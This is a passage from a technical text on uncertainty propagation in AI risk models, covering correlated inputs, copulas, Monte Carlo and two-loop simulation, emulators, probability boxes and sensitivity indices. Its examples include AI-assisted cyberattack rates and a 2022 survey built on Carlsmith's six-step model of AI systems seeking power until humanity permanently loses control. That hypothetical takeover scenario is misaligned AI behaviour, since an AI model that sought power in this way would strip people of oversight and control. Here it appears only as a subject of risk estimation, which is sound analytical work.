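The distribution of the rate depends on how N, a and p vary together, as well as on their separate distributions. The analyst therefore has to decide, for example, whether a large number of capable groups would probably come with a high chance of success per attempt. If high values tend to coincide, the interval for the rate widens and the mean rate rises. If high values of one input tend to accompany low values of another, the interval narrows and the mean falls.

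In the example, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the effect easy to calculate:

ln(rate) = ln N + ln a + ln p

Each logarithm is normally distributed, and the 90% interval of a normal distribution reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. The interval for N reaches a factor of 4 either side of its median, so the standard deviation of ln N is ln 4 / 1.645, or 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.98 for ln a and 1.40 for ln p. Suppose the logarithms are jointly normal and every pair has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in lockstep. The variance of the sum, which is its standard deviation squared, is then

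Var(ln rate) = σN² + σa² + σp² + 2ρ(σNσa + σNσp + σaσp) = 3.63 + 6.75ρ

The median rate stays at 0.01 per year whatever the correlation. If s is the standard deviation of ln(rate), the 90% interval runs from the median divided by e^(1.645s) to the median multiplied by e^(1.645s), and the mean is the median times e^(s²/2).

| Correlation ρ | s | 90% interval, per year | Mean, per year | Chance that the rate exceeds 1 per year |
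|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.90 | 0.0004 to 0.23 | 0.061 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.0001 to 0.78 | 0.33 | 4% |
| 1 (fully dependent) | 3.22 | 0.00005 to 2 | 1.8 | 8% |

Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together gives the interval in the last row. An analyst who combines ranges this way has assumed full dependence, perhaps without meaning to.

The mean of 1.8 is somewhat suspect because half of it comes from the roughly one in 1,600 cases where the rate is above 320 catastrophes per year. An expert who gave the three ranges separately never had to consider such a combination of inputs. Strong dependence gives weight to the far tails of the input distributions, so the analyst should check the most extreme combinations before relying on the mean.

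### Why the inputs move together

N, a and p all depend on how much AI helps attackers. If it helps more than expected, more groups will be capable of an attempt, each will be able to try more often, and each attempt will be more likely to succeed. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the steps of a single attack: an AI system that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for hiding it from detection. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

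Dependence between inputs is still a problem when experts give conditional probabilities. If each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, multiplying the probabilities is correct for any one set of values, but an expert can be unsure about several of those values for the same reason. Suppose an expert thinks that two steps each have either a 10% or a 90% chance of success, with both values equally likely. The average chance of completing both steps is 25% if the two uncertainties are unrelated, but 41% if the steps are either both easy or both hard.

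Dependence has the opposite effect on the mean when an attacker needs only one of the steps to work. With the same numbers, the average chance that at least one of the two attempts works falls from 75% to 59%, assuming that their outcomes are independent once their probabilities are fixed. Whether it is cautious to assume independence therefore depends on the structure of the model.

Some pairs of inputs could also move in opposite directions. If most of the additional groups are novices, a larger N would mean a lower average p. A correlation of −0.5 between ln N and ln p, with ln a independent of both, gives an interval of 0.0008 to 0.13 and a mean of 0.034. Murray and colleagues expect a positive correlation in cybercrime, because a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but their models do not include this relationship.

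### From the Fermi paradox to AI risk

A 2022 dispute over the risk from AI was largely about whether to treat the inputs as independent. The disputed method came from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the galaxy holds many civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. That expectation is usually based on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets where life arises.

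Sandberg and colleagues argued that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. In their toy example, nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each of 100 billion stars. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives an expected 100 inhabited stars and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. Drawing each factor independently and at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

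They also applied the idea to published estimates by picking one author's figure for the first factor, perhaps another author's for the second, and so on, then multiplying the figures to get a synthetic estimate. In about 30% of these synthetic estimates, the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy was below one.

This procedure treats authors' figures for different factors as independent, but they may not be. Sandberg and colleagues note that much of the disagreement about two factors, "habitable planet" and "life arises", is over which requirements belong to each. An author who includes a strict requirement in one factor can leave it out of the other. Combining that author's low figure for the first factor with another author's low figure for the second may count the same requirement twice.

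Their main conclusion relies less on independence than this might suggest. If all nine factors in the toy example rise and fall together, the expected number of inhabited stars jumps from 100 to about 5,000, but the chance that the galaxy is empty rises only from 21% to about 28%. In their assessment of the science, the uncertainty about whether life arises spans some 200 orders of magnitude, while every other factor they assess spans fewer than ten. When one input dominates the uncertainty this much, its correlation with the others hardly matters.

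### A survey that mixed people's answers

The AI application used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which, in the wording that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) quotes, "grant significant power in today's world".
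2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended and high-impact ways.
5. This scales up until humanity permanently loses power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

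Carlsmith's probabilities originally multiplied to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also warned that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the product, and that a catastrophe could happen without every step being true.

Later in 2022, an entrant in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy, applied the method of Sandberg and colleagues to a slightly altered version of these steps. The entrant surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The entrant then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts, picking a respondent's answer at random for each step. More than half of the forecasts were below 3%, a level that the fund had said would greatly change its plans.

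The mechanism is the same as in the toy example. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% on the sixth step can't raise that product. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each forecast to odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25), multiplying the odds of all n forecasts, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. The simple mean of the same forecasts was about 9.6%. Dependence affects the two averages very differently, though this doesn't settle which one suits a decision.

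A commenter objected with an example of two people. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance, and Bjorn gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. The commenter contrasted this with 0.4%, attributing the lower figure to taking a geometric mean or splitting the estimate into steps. These operations have different effects. Taking the geometric mean of odds gives 0.4% even if each person's six answers are kept together. Mixing their answers across steps while keeping the simple mean gives 2.6%.

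After another commenter suggested comparing the synthetic forecasts with the respondents' own, the entrant multiplied each respondent's answers together without mixing.

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Aida and Bjorn, answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Aida and Bjorn, answers mixed | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Survey, answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Survey, answers mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

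In the survey, mixing cut the simple mean by nearly half, as one would expect if people who give a high probability for one step tend to give high probabilities for others. It changed the geometric mean of odds much less, because the average of a sum of logarithms does not depend on how its parts vary together. The median in the running example stays at 0.01 whatever the correlation for the same reason. The geometric mean of odds still changed a little because odds grow much faster than probabilities near 100%, and because some respondents had skipped questions.

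Mixing their answers is equivalent to tossing a separate coin for each step to decide whether Aida or Bjorn is right, so only one synthetic forecast in 32 matches either person's actual view. But the two probably disagree because of some general difference in how they see AI, which affects all six answers.

The entrant called this the strongest argument against the method and replied with a table of correlations between the respondents' answers. The table showed more correlations than chance would produce, and more of them were positive than negative, which the entrant accepted as some evidence that respondents tend to be generally optimistic or pessimistic. Most of the correlations involved the step about how hard it is to build safe systems. The entrant judged independence a reasonable assumption because a version of the model with only four steps had given a similar geometric mean of odds.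 After seeing the unmixed figures, the entrant estimated that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, and thought this tolerable given that the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

That defence is sound for the geometric mean of odds but weaker for the simple mean and for the width of the distribution. The table marked correlations that were statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 42 respondents a correlation must be about 0.3 to reach that level. Smaller correlations can still widen the distribution when there are several of them. If n inputs have equally wide distributions on a logarithmic scale and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the log of their product is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times its value under independence. With six steps, a correlation of only 0.2 between every pair doubles the variance, yet any one of those correlations would usually not be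 statistically significant in this survey.

One argument for mixing different respondents' answers is that it produces billions of possible combinations from 42 sets of answers. Another is that it removes a bias if each person's answers are correlated across steps only because of temperament. The correlation between answers can't show whether mixing is justified, because it measures how opinions are related, and an analyst needs to know whether the quantities themselves are correlated. For example, a world in which safe AI is hard to build seems likely to be one in which unsafe AI is hard to contain, since a more capable system would probably make both harder.

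### Conditioning on a shared cause

An analyst who knows why the inputs vary together can include the cause in the model. Murray and colleagues recommend this when several steps share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, which becomes a separate variable in the Bayesian network. They do this for AI ability in their cyber models and note that conditioning on benchmark scores helps account for correlation between steps.

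In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of inputs would result if one shared cause, such as how much AI helps attackers, accounted for half the variance of each input's logarithm. Once the amount of help is fixed, the remaining uncertainties are independent. With help at its median level, the interval for the rate is 0.001 to 0.09. With help at its 95th percentile, the median rate is 0.42 and the interval is 0.05 to 3.9. The ends of each interval differ by a factor of about 80, compared with about 6,000 when the amount of help is unknown.

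This approach fits best when the shared cause is a choice, such as the assumed level of AI ability, because the analyst then needs a distribution for it only to produce a single overall figure. The analyst still has to account for any other shared causes. For example, two AI systems with the same benchmark score may differ in how useful they are to criminals, and a wave of arrests could reduce both the number of groups and how often they attack.

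### Keeping each expert's answers together

If the same people estimated every input, each run of the simulation can pick one expert at random and draw all the inputs from that expert's distributions. The cyber study does this, while the contest entrant did the opposite. This method is also preferable because experts may picture different mechanisms when they estimate a narrow step, and Murray and colleagues warn that combining such estimates can produce results that don't correspond to any coherent scenario.

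Sampling by expert preserves the dependence that comes from disagreement between experts, but not the dependence within one expert's uncertainty. The experts in the cyber study didn't say how their errors on different quantities might be related. Once the simulation has picked an expert and a level of AI ability, it draws that expert's inputs independently. The interval will therefore be too narrow for an expert who thinks AI might be far more useful in every respect.

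The method also links each expert's answers very closely. If Bjorn proves badly wrong about the first step, it makes sense to trust his other five answers less, but not to discard them. The method can't be used if one specialist estimated the number of criminal groups and another estimated the chance that malware works, because nobody has given a complete set of answers.

### Correlations and copulas

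When there is no known common cause to model and no complete sets of answers, the analyst can specify the dependence directly with a copula. A copula joins separate distributions into a joint distribution without changing any of them. Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas for cascading risks, such as related failures across several AI agents. Murray and colleagues describe copulas as an option but leave them out of the cyber study for simplicity.

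With the Gaussian copula, the most common kind, the computer draws correlated normal numbers, one per input. It converts each number to a percentile and takes the value at that percentile of the input's own distribution. This works for beta and PERT distributions as well as lognormals. For the lognormal inputs in the example, it gives exactly the results in the first table.

Few experts can judge a correlation coefficient directly, but they can answer a question such as "If p turned out to be above your median, how likely is it that N would be above your median too?" Under a Gaussian copula, the answer should be

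1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A reply of 50% therefore means no correlation, and a reply of two-thirds means a correlation of 0.5.

The number of such questions grows quickly, because a model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The answers also have to be consistent. If N and a have a correlation of 0.9, and so do a and p, then N and p must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Jackson and colleagues add that the new quantities may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose, and they see the difficulty as an argument for models with fewer parameters. In the example, an analyst could ask for the total number of attempts per year instead of N and a separately, which leaves one pair to judge instead of three. The expert then has to account mentally for the link between N and a.

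A compromise that takes less work is to use the same correlation for every pair of inputs and run the model at a few values of it. In a large model, even a rough value is better than zero. With ten equally uncertain inputs, a correlation of 0.2 between every pair makes the variance of the log of their product 2.8 times what it would be with no correlation.

The choice of copula matters most for extreme outcomes. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, when one input is in its top 5%, the other is in its top 5% about 24% of the time. For the top 0.1%, the figure is about 5%. If the inputs' most extreme values would all come from the same breakthrough in AI, the Gaussian copula understates how often they occur together. Other copulas keep extreme values linked, but there is no record of catastrophes to fit them to, so choosing one is also a judgement.

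### Bounds that hold for any dependence

If nobody can defend a particular correlation, the analyst can calculate the range of the answer under every possible form of dependence. The mean of a product of positive inputs is highest under full dependence, which gives 1.8 per year in the example. The lowest possible mean is 0.01, the same as the median, and it occurs when the logarithms of the inputs offset one another exactly, so that the rate is always 0.01. Without an assumption about dependence, the mean could therefore be anywhere between 0.01 and 1.8 given the three distributions.

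Full dependence doesn't give the highest possible 95th percentile. It puts the most extreme values of all three inputs together in a few very bad cases, whereas another pattern could spread them out so that more cases are moderately bad. Dividing the 5% chance equally among the inputs gives a simple upper limit. The values that N, a and p each have a 1.67% chance of exceeding are about 120, 4 and 0.02. The chance that at least one input exceeds its value is at most 5%, however the inputs are related, so the 95th percentile of the rate can't be above 120 × 4 × 0.02, or about 9.5 per year without rounding the inputs. The same argument at the low end shows that the 5th percentile can't be below about 0.00001.

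Such wide bounds are of little use as a forecast, but they can show whether a decision depends on the correlations. Suppose a regulator accepts a mean rate of at most 0.001 per year. The mean is at least 0.01 under every form of dependence, so it exceeds the limit and the analyst doesn't need to ask experts about correlations. If the limit is 0.1, the mean is acceptable when the inputs are independent (0.061) but too high when their correlation is 0.5 (0.33). The analyst then has to find out how the inputs are related before the regulator can use the estimate.

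## Running the uncertainty through the model

The exact results for the running example hold because its inputs are independent and lognormal, and the product of such quantities is also lognormal. If the analyst gives p a beta distribution, or adds a second route to catastrophe, the formula no longer applies. Analysts therefore usually use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and looking at the spread of the outputs.

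### Monte Carlo sampling

1. For each input, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and take the value at that percentile of the input's distribution.
2. Enter these values into the model and record the output.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are n outputs.
4. Sort the outputs. The middle one estimates the median, and those 5% and 95% of the way up the list estimate the ends of the 90% interval. The average of all n estimates the mean.

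Suppose the first three random numbers are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.90. The 70th percentile of N is 31 groups, the 25th percentile of a is 0.26 attempts per group per year, and the 90th percentile of p is 0.006. Multiplying these gives the first recorded rate, about 0.048 per year. Drawing a separate random number for each input makes the inputs independent, and a copula would link them at this step.

A million runs give a median of 0.01 per year, a 90% interval of 0.0004 to 0.23 and a mean of 0.061. These match the exact results for independent inputs. Testing a program on a case like this before giving it distributions that have no exact answer is useful for catching programming mistakes, though it can't show that the model is right.

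The mean is six times the median because high draws raise the average much more than low draws reduce it. The 95th percentile is 0.22 above the median, while the 5th percentile is less than 0.01 below it. About 83% of the draws are below the mean, and half of the mean comes from the 2.8% of draws with rates above 0.38 per year.

### How many runs are enough

Two analysts who run the same model with different random numbers get slightly different answers. The standard error of the mean, which measures the typical size of this difference, is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by the square root of the number of runs. For a percentile, the error depends on how many outputs happen to fall below the true value. With 1,000 runs, the estimated 95th percentile will probably lie between the true 93.6th and 96.4th percentiles, which in the example are 0.18 and 0.31 per year.

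| Runs | Standard error of the median | Of the 95th percentile | Of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 13% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 4% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Ten thousand runs are enough for the 95th percentile here, since its 4% error hardly matters when the ends of the interval differ by a factor of 500. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 160,000 runs. The mean needs more than twice as many runs as the 95th percentile for the same relative error because it depends heavily on a few extreme draws. Adding runs makes the ends of the interval more precise but doesn't narrow it, because its width comes from uncertainty about N, a and p.

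### Latin hypercube sampling and rare outcomes

Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly than simple random sampling. The analyst divides each input's distribution into n slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and shuffles each input's values before combining them into n sets. With 100 runs, exactly five values of p come from the top 5% of its distribution, whereas with simple random sampling any number from one to nine would not be unusual.

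Latin hypercube sampling removes the error from sampling each input unevenly, but not the error from how the inputs happen to combine. The gain is therefore large when the inputs' effects add up and smaller when they multiply. In the example, for large n, it reduces the standard error by about 40% for the median, 20% for the 95th percentile and 13% for the mean. It is more useful when each run of the model takes minutes, because if a run takes a microsecond, it is simpler to do more runs.

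Neither method is efficient for very rare outcomes. The chance that the rate exceeds 10 per year is about 1 in 7,000, so 10,000 runs would typically include one or two such cases. Estimating that chance with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 cases, or about 700,000 runs.

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. The analyst draws the inputs from distributions shifted towards the rare outcome, then weights each run by how probable its inputs are under the original distributions compared with the shifted ones. Raising the medians of N, a and p to about 77, 3.1 and 0.042 puts half of the runs above 10 per year. About 400 runs then give the same 10% error.

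The tail probability is precise only in a numerical sense, because a rate above 10 per year usually requires at least one input far above its 95th percentile, where the lognormal curve is an assumption that no expert has confirmed. Before computing it more precisely, an analyst should try a different curve and see how much the answer changes.

### Keeping chance and ignorance in separate loops

The simulation so far gives a distribution for the rate of catastrophes. Someone planning for the next decade may instead want to know whether a catastrophe will happen, which also depends on chance. The standard way to separate uncertainty about the rate from chance is a simulation with two loops. The outer loop draws a value for each quantity that is fixed but unknown. The inner loop holds those values constant and simulates chance events many times, so each pass through the outer loop produces a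 distribution of outcomes.

In the example, let N, a and p be averages over the coming decade, so that each has a single, unknown value. The outer loop draws all three and calculates a rate. The inner loop simulates many decades in which catastrophes arrive at random at that rate, and records the share of decades with at least one. That share approaches 1 − e^(−10 × rate), so this formula can replace the inner loop. The median chance of at least one catastrophe in the decade is 9.5%, with a 90% interval from 0.4% to 90%.

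If the analyst merges the loops, each run draws new values of N, a and p, simulates one decade and records the number of catastrophes. At least one catastrophe occurs in 22% of these decades, and the 90% interval for the number of catastrophes is 0 to 3. The 22% is a fair summary for someone who has to bet on one decade. But a rate known to be exactly 0.025 per year would also give 22%, and further research into attackers could not change that figure, whereas in this example research could move it almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

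A worse mistake is to draw new values of N, a and p for every simulated year, which is easy to do by accident in a spreadsheet. This raises the estimated chance of a catastrophe within a decade from the correct 22% to 36%. If the same averages applied for a century, it would raise the estimate from 59% to 99%. Redrawing treats uncertainty about a fixed value as if it were yearly variation that averages out, but if p is really 0.0001, it is 0.0001 every year. An input that does change from year to year, such as a number of groups that falls after arrests, belongs in the inner loop, but the unknown average and spread of those changes belong in the outer one.

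*Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) applies the scheme to a coastal dike, which fails if waves push away the blocks on its seaward face. The height and steepness of the waves vary with the weather. Eight quantities are fixed but uncertain: the blocks' density and thickness, the dike's slope, a factor for error in the model, and the four numbers that define the two wave distributions. The outer loop uses 10,000 random sets of these eight values, plus the 256 combinations of their lowest and highest values, which random sampling would almost certainly miss. For each set, the inner loop draws 10 million wave conditions. This produces 10,256 curves, each giving the dike's yearly chance of failure under one set of values.

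### What SaferAI's output distributions describe

Murray and colleagues use a single loop for SaferAI's cyber models. Each run draws a value for every factor and calculates the expected loss, without simulating which attacks succeed. They left out a second loop to keep the first models simple, but list a two-loop version as a possible extension. The distributions they report therefore show uncertainty about the mean annual loss, not how losses vary from year to year. The loss in a bad year could be far above a distribution's 95th percentile.

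In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues plot these distributions for all nine scenarios at three levels of AI ability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and AI that can solve the hardest task they selected from each benchmark. In nearly every scenario, the variance grows and the curve flattens as the assumed AI becomes more capable. The researchers interpret this as an increase in tail risk. Part of the widening and flattening would happen even if the experts were no less certain in relative terms, because doubling every possible loss makes a curve twice as wide and half as high.

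They also compared the distributions for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms after removing the effect of scale, by subtracting each distribution's median and dividing by the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. The human experts' distributions still had heavier tails at each higher level of ability, which is better evidence that the experts were less sure about AI that nobody had yet seen. With AI assistance, the mean of the experts' estimates was above the 75th percentile, as it is in the running example, where the mean is 0.061 and the 75th percentile is 0.036.

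The experts simulated by a language model showed no such pattern, and their uncertainty was lowest for the AI of October 2025. Simulated experts supplied all the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight scenarios, so those curves are weaker evidence of how uncertainty grows with AI's ability.

### Emulators for slow simulations

The dike analysis required about 100 billion evaluations of its model, which was feasible because the model is a one-line formula. Most current AI risk models are also fast enough to run directly. An agent-based simulation, in which many attackers, defenders and firms react to one another, could take much longer. At an hour per run, 10,000 runs would take one computer more than a year.

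With only 59 runs, an analyst can get a rough upper limit. If the inputs are random draws, the largest of the 59 outputs has a 95% chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile, whatever the model. However, it may be far above that percentile, and the runs give little information about the rest of the distribution. An emulator makes better use of a few runs by estimating the output at settings between them.

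The traditional choice of emulator is a Gaussian process. It treats the simulator's outputs at any set of input settings as jointly normal, with a stronger correlation between outputs whose inputs are close together. The analyst first runs the simulator at settings spread across the input ranges. The computer then fits an average level m, a variance σ² and a length scale for each input, which is roughly how far that input has to move before the output becomes hard to predict from its earlier value. For a deterministic simulator, the estimate at a new setting and its variance are

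estimate = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = σ² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y is the list of outputs from the runs, K is the table of covariances between those outputs, and k is the list of their covariances with the output at the new setting.

With a single run, the formulas for the emulator's estimate and variance reduce to m + r(y − m) and σ²(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two outputs. Suppose m is 10, σ is 4, and an agent-based simulation run at one setting gives y = 16 successful attacks per year. At a nearby setting with r = 0.9, the emulator's estimate is 15.4 with a standard deviation of 1.7. At a distant setting with r = 0.1, the estimate is 10.6 with a standard deviation of almost 4, so the analyst learns almost nothing about that setting from the run.

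The emulator's reported error measures uncertainty about what the simulator would have returned, not the difference between the simulator and the real world. To carry this error into the final interval, the analyst draws each output from the emulator's normal distribution instead of always using its best estimate. If the simulator uses random numbers, the emulator needs an extra variance term for that noise.

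Emulators have their own weaknesses. Collins and colleagues point out that the time needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes fitting take eight times as long. The usual version also assumes that the output is about equally smooth everywhere. An agent-based model might have a tipping point, such as when one more successful attack sets off a wave of imitators, and the emulator can be wrong by much more than its stated error near that point. Emulators built from regression trees, which divide the input space into regions, handle sudden jumps better. The analyst should check either kind of emulator against simulator runs that weren't used to fit it, including some near the extremes.

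### Inputs known only as a range

The methods so far require a distribution for each input. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, object that even the two-loop scheme often forces analysts to make assumptions they can't justify. Suppose we know only that p lies between 0.0001 and 0.01. Analysts commonly give p a uniform distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely.

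Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, illustrates the problem with two quantities, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. These ranges alone imply only that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. If both quantities are also uniform and independent, the chance that the product is above 0.18 is only 2.6%, even though those values make up a seventh of the range. When Ferson asked a mailing list of risk analysts about the product, about two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the plain range, and almost a third proposed a probabilistic method.

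With a probability box, or p-box, an analyst doesn't have to choose a distribution. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) defines it as a pair of curves that enclose the unknown cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that a quantity is at or below each value. For an input known only as a range, one curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the lowest value and the other at the highest. Any distribution between the two curves is allowed, including one that puts all the probability on a single value.

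In the example, we keep the lognormal distributions for N and a, and assume p is certain to lie within its range. Setting p to 0.0001 and then to 0.01 gives the two bounding curves for the rate. They have the same shape, with medians of 0.001 and 0.1 per year.

| Treatment of p | 90% interval for the rate, per year | Chance that the rate exceeds 0.1 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original lognormal | 0.0004 to 0.23 | 11% |
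| Uniform | 0.0026 to 0.45 | 28% |
| Uniform on a logarithmic scale | 0.0005 to 0.21 | 11% |
| P-box | Ends no lower than 0.0001 and no higher than 0.84 | Between 0.02% and 50% |

Both uniform distributions are meant to favour no value of p, but one makes a rate above 0.1 two and a half times as likely as the other does. The uniform distribution on the ordinary scale puts about 90% of its probability above 0.001, the median of the original distribution, although the stated range gives no reason to do so.

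Ferson's main argument for bounds is that a made-up distribution can make extreme outcomes look rarer than they are, and a risk analysis should protect against those outcomes. The argument is strongest for quantities that vary, because they have a real distribution that the analyst doesn't know. Ferson concedes that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, and p in the example is such a number.

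O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) reject the approach, arguing that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They were responding to test problems from a 2002 workshop on representing expert knowledge, and they also argue that the problems don't resemble the information experts can realistically provide. An expert on p will rarely believe that 0.0001 is a firm limit while having no idea whether 0.001 is more plausible than 0.009.

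A p-box can use such extra information without requiring a full distribution. If the expert also says that p is as likely to be above 0.001 as below it, and p is independent of N and a, the chance that the rate exceeds 0.1 per year must lie between about 2% and 27%. These bounds still depend on the range being right, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. A p-box built from an expert's lowest and highest values can therefore seem cautious but exclude the truth.

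Murray and colleagues note that methods with imprecise probabilities separate chance from ignorance cleanly but can be demanding to compute in large models, and they chose ordinary distributions. For a simple product like the one in the example, a p-box takes almost no extra work. When someone has largely guessed an input's distribution, a p-box is useful for checking whether a decision depends on that guess, as the bounds for unknown dependence are. With only the range for p, the mean rate could be anywhere from 0.0023 to 0.23 per year, so a regulator with a limit of 0.1 would still need someone to judge which values of p are more likely.

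## Finding which inputs drive the interval

An analyst who wants a narrower interval has to decide which input to study next. Sensitivity analysis helps by giving each input a sensitivity index, a number that shows how much of the uncertainty in the model's output is due to that input. Several kinds of index exist, and they can rank the same inputs differently.

### Varying one input at a time

The simplest method is to set every input to its best guess, move one of them to its low and high values, put it back and move the next. In the running example, moving p across its 90% interval takes the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 per year. Moving a takes it from 0.002 to 0.05, and moving N takes it from 0.0025 to 0.04. This ranks the three inputs correctly, but the highest rate it produces is 0.1, while the 95th percentile is 0.23 when all three vary independently. The method misses very high rates because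 they usually need two or three high inputs at once, and it moves only one input at a time.

The ranking can also be wrong when inputs interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, illustrate this with two medical tests and a disease. Changing the probability that either test alone is positive has little effect on the probability of disease, but raising both together increases it steeply. A risk model in which two safeguards must both fail for a catastrophe to occur behaves similarly. If the best guess is that the first safeguard almost never fails, the reliability of the second appears not to matter.

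Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Suppose each input's range is one side of a box. The method only tests points on lines through the centre, all of which lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) report in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that with ten inputs, this ball fills only 0.25% of the box. The method is adequate for a linear model, where an input has the same effect everywhere. However, they reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third varied inputs one at a time, although at least 61% of the papers used nonlinear models. They suggest this is partly because varying all the inputs together can produce an inconveniently wide distribution.

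### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much each input contributes to the variance of the output while all the inputs vary. Each input Xᵢ has a first-order index S and a total index T:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

To find an input's first-order index, the analyst fixes that input at one value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. It is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except this one.

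If the inputs are independent, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the difference is due to interactions. An input with a high first-order index is a good subject for research. Analysts can safely fix an input at any reasonable value if its total index is very low. A low first-order index alone does not justify this, because the input may still matter through interactions.

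The running example needs no simulation if the output is the logarithm of the rate. The logarithm is a sum, so the inputs don't interact, and both indices for each input equal its share of the total variance, 3.63. N contributes 0.71 (20%), a contributes 0.96 (26%) and p contributes 1.96 (54%). The indices for the rate itself are very different.

| Input | Either index, for ln(rate) | First-order index, for the rate | Total index, for the rate |
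|---|---|---|---|
| N | 20% | 3% | 52% |
| a | 26% | 4% | 63% |
| p | 54% | 17% | 88% |

The first-order indices for the rate add up to only 24%, because a high value of one input matters much more when the others are high too. About half of the variance comes from draws with a rate above 14 per year, which make up 1 in 14,000 of all draws. A simulation with 10,000 draws would include none of these about half the time, so its estimates of the indices would be unreliable.

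The logarithm of the output is better for explaining the width of the interval, because the ends differ by a factor of about 500 and the analyst wants to reduce that factor. But the results apply only to the logarithm. Castaings, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Strategies in Density-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, caution that variance-based results for a rescaled output are hard to transfer back to the original one. The analyst also can't take logarithms if the output can be zero, as damage is in a year without attacks.

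### Borgonovo's delta

Variance is a poor summary of a heavy-tailed distribution, and it may not exist. Castaings and colleagues give the example of the Pareto distribution, which analysts often use for extreme losses. If its tail exponent is below 2, its variance is infinite, so Sobol indices are undefined.

Borgonovo (2012), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, proposes an index called delta that uses the whole output distribution:

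δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the output when every input is uncertain, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its density once Xᵢ is known. Half the area between the two curves is the share of the probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Delta is the average of this share over the possible values of Xᵢ. It is 0 if the output doesn't depend on the input, and 1 for all the inputs taken together.

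In the example, delta is 0.16 for N, 0.19 for a and 0.33 for p. These values are the same for the rate and its logarithm, because taking the logarithm doesn't change how much probability has to move. The inputs' deltas don't have to add up to 1.

Delta depends mainly on how much probability moves, not how far, so a shift to slightly higher rates can count as much as a shift to disastrous ones. It can also take more computing than Sobol indices. With 10,000 draws, Sobol indices for three independent inputs need about 50,000 model runs, while a brute-force calculation of delta needs about 300 million. Better sampling schemes, such as those Castaings and colleagues tested on a model of a nuclear waste site, cut the number of runs for delta by several orders of magnitude.

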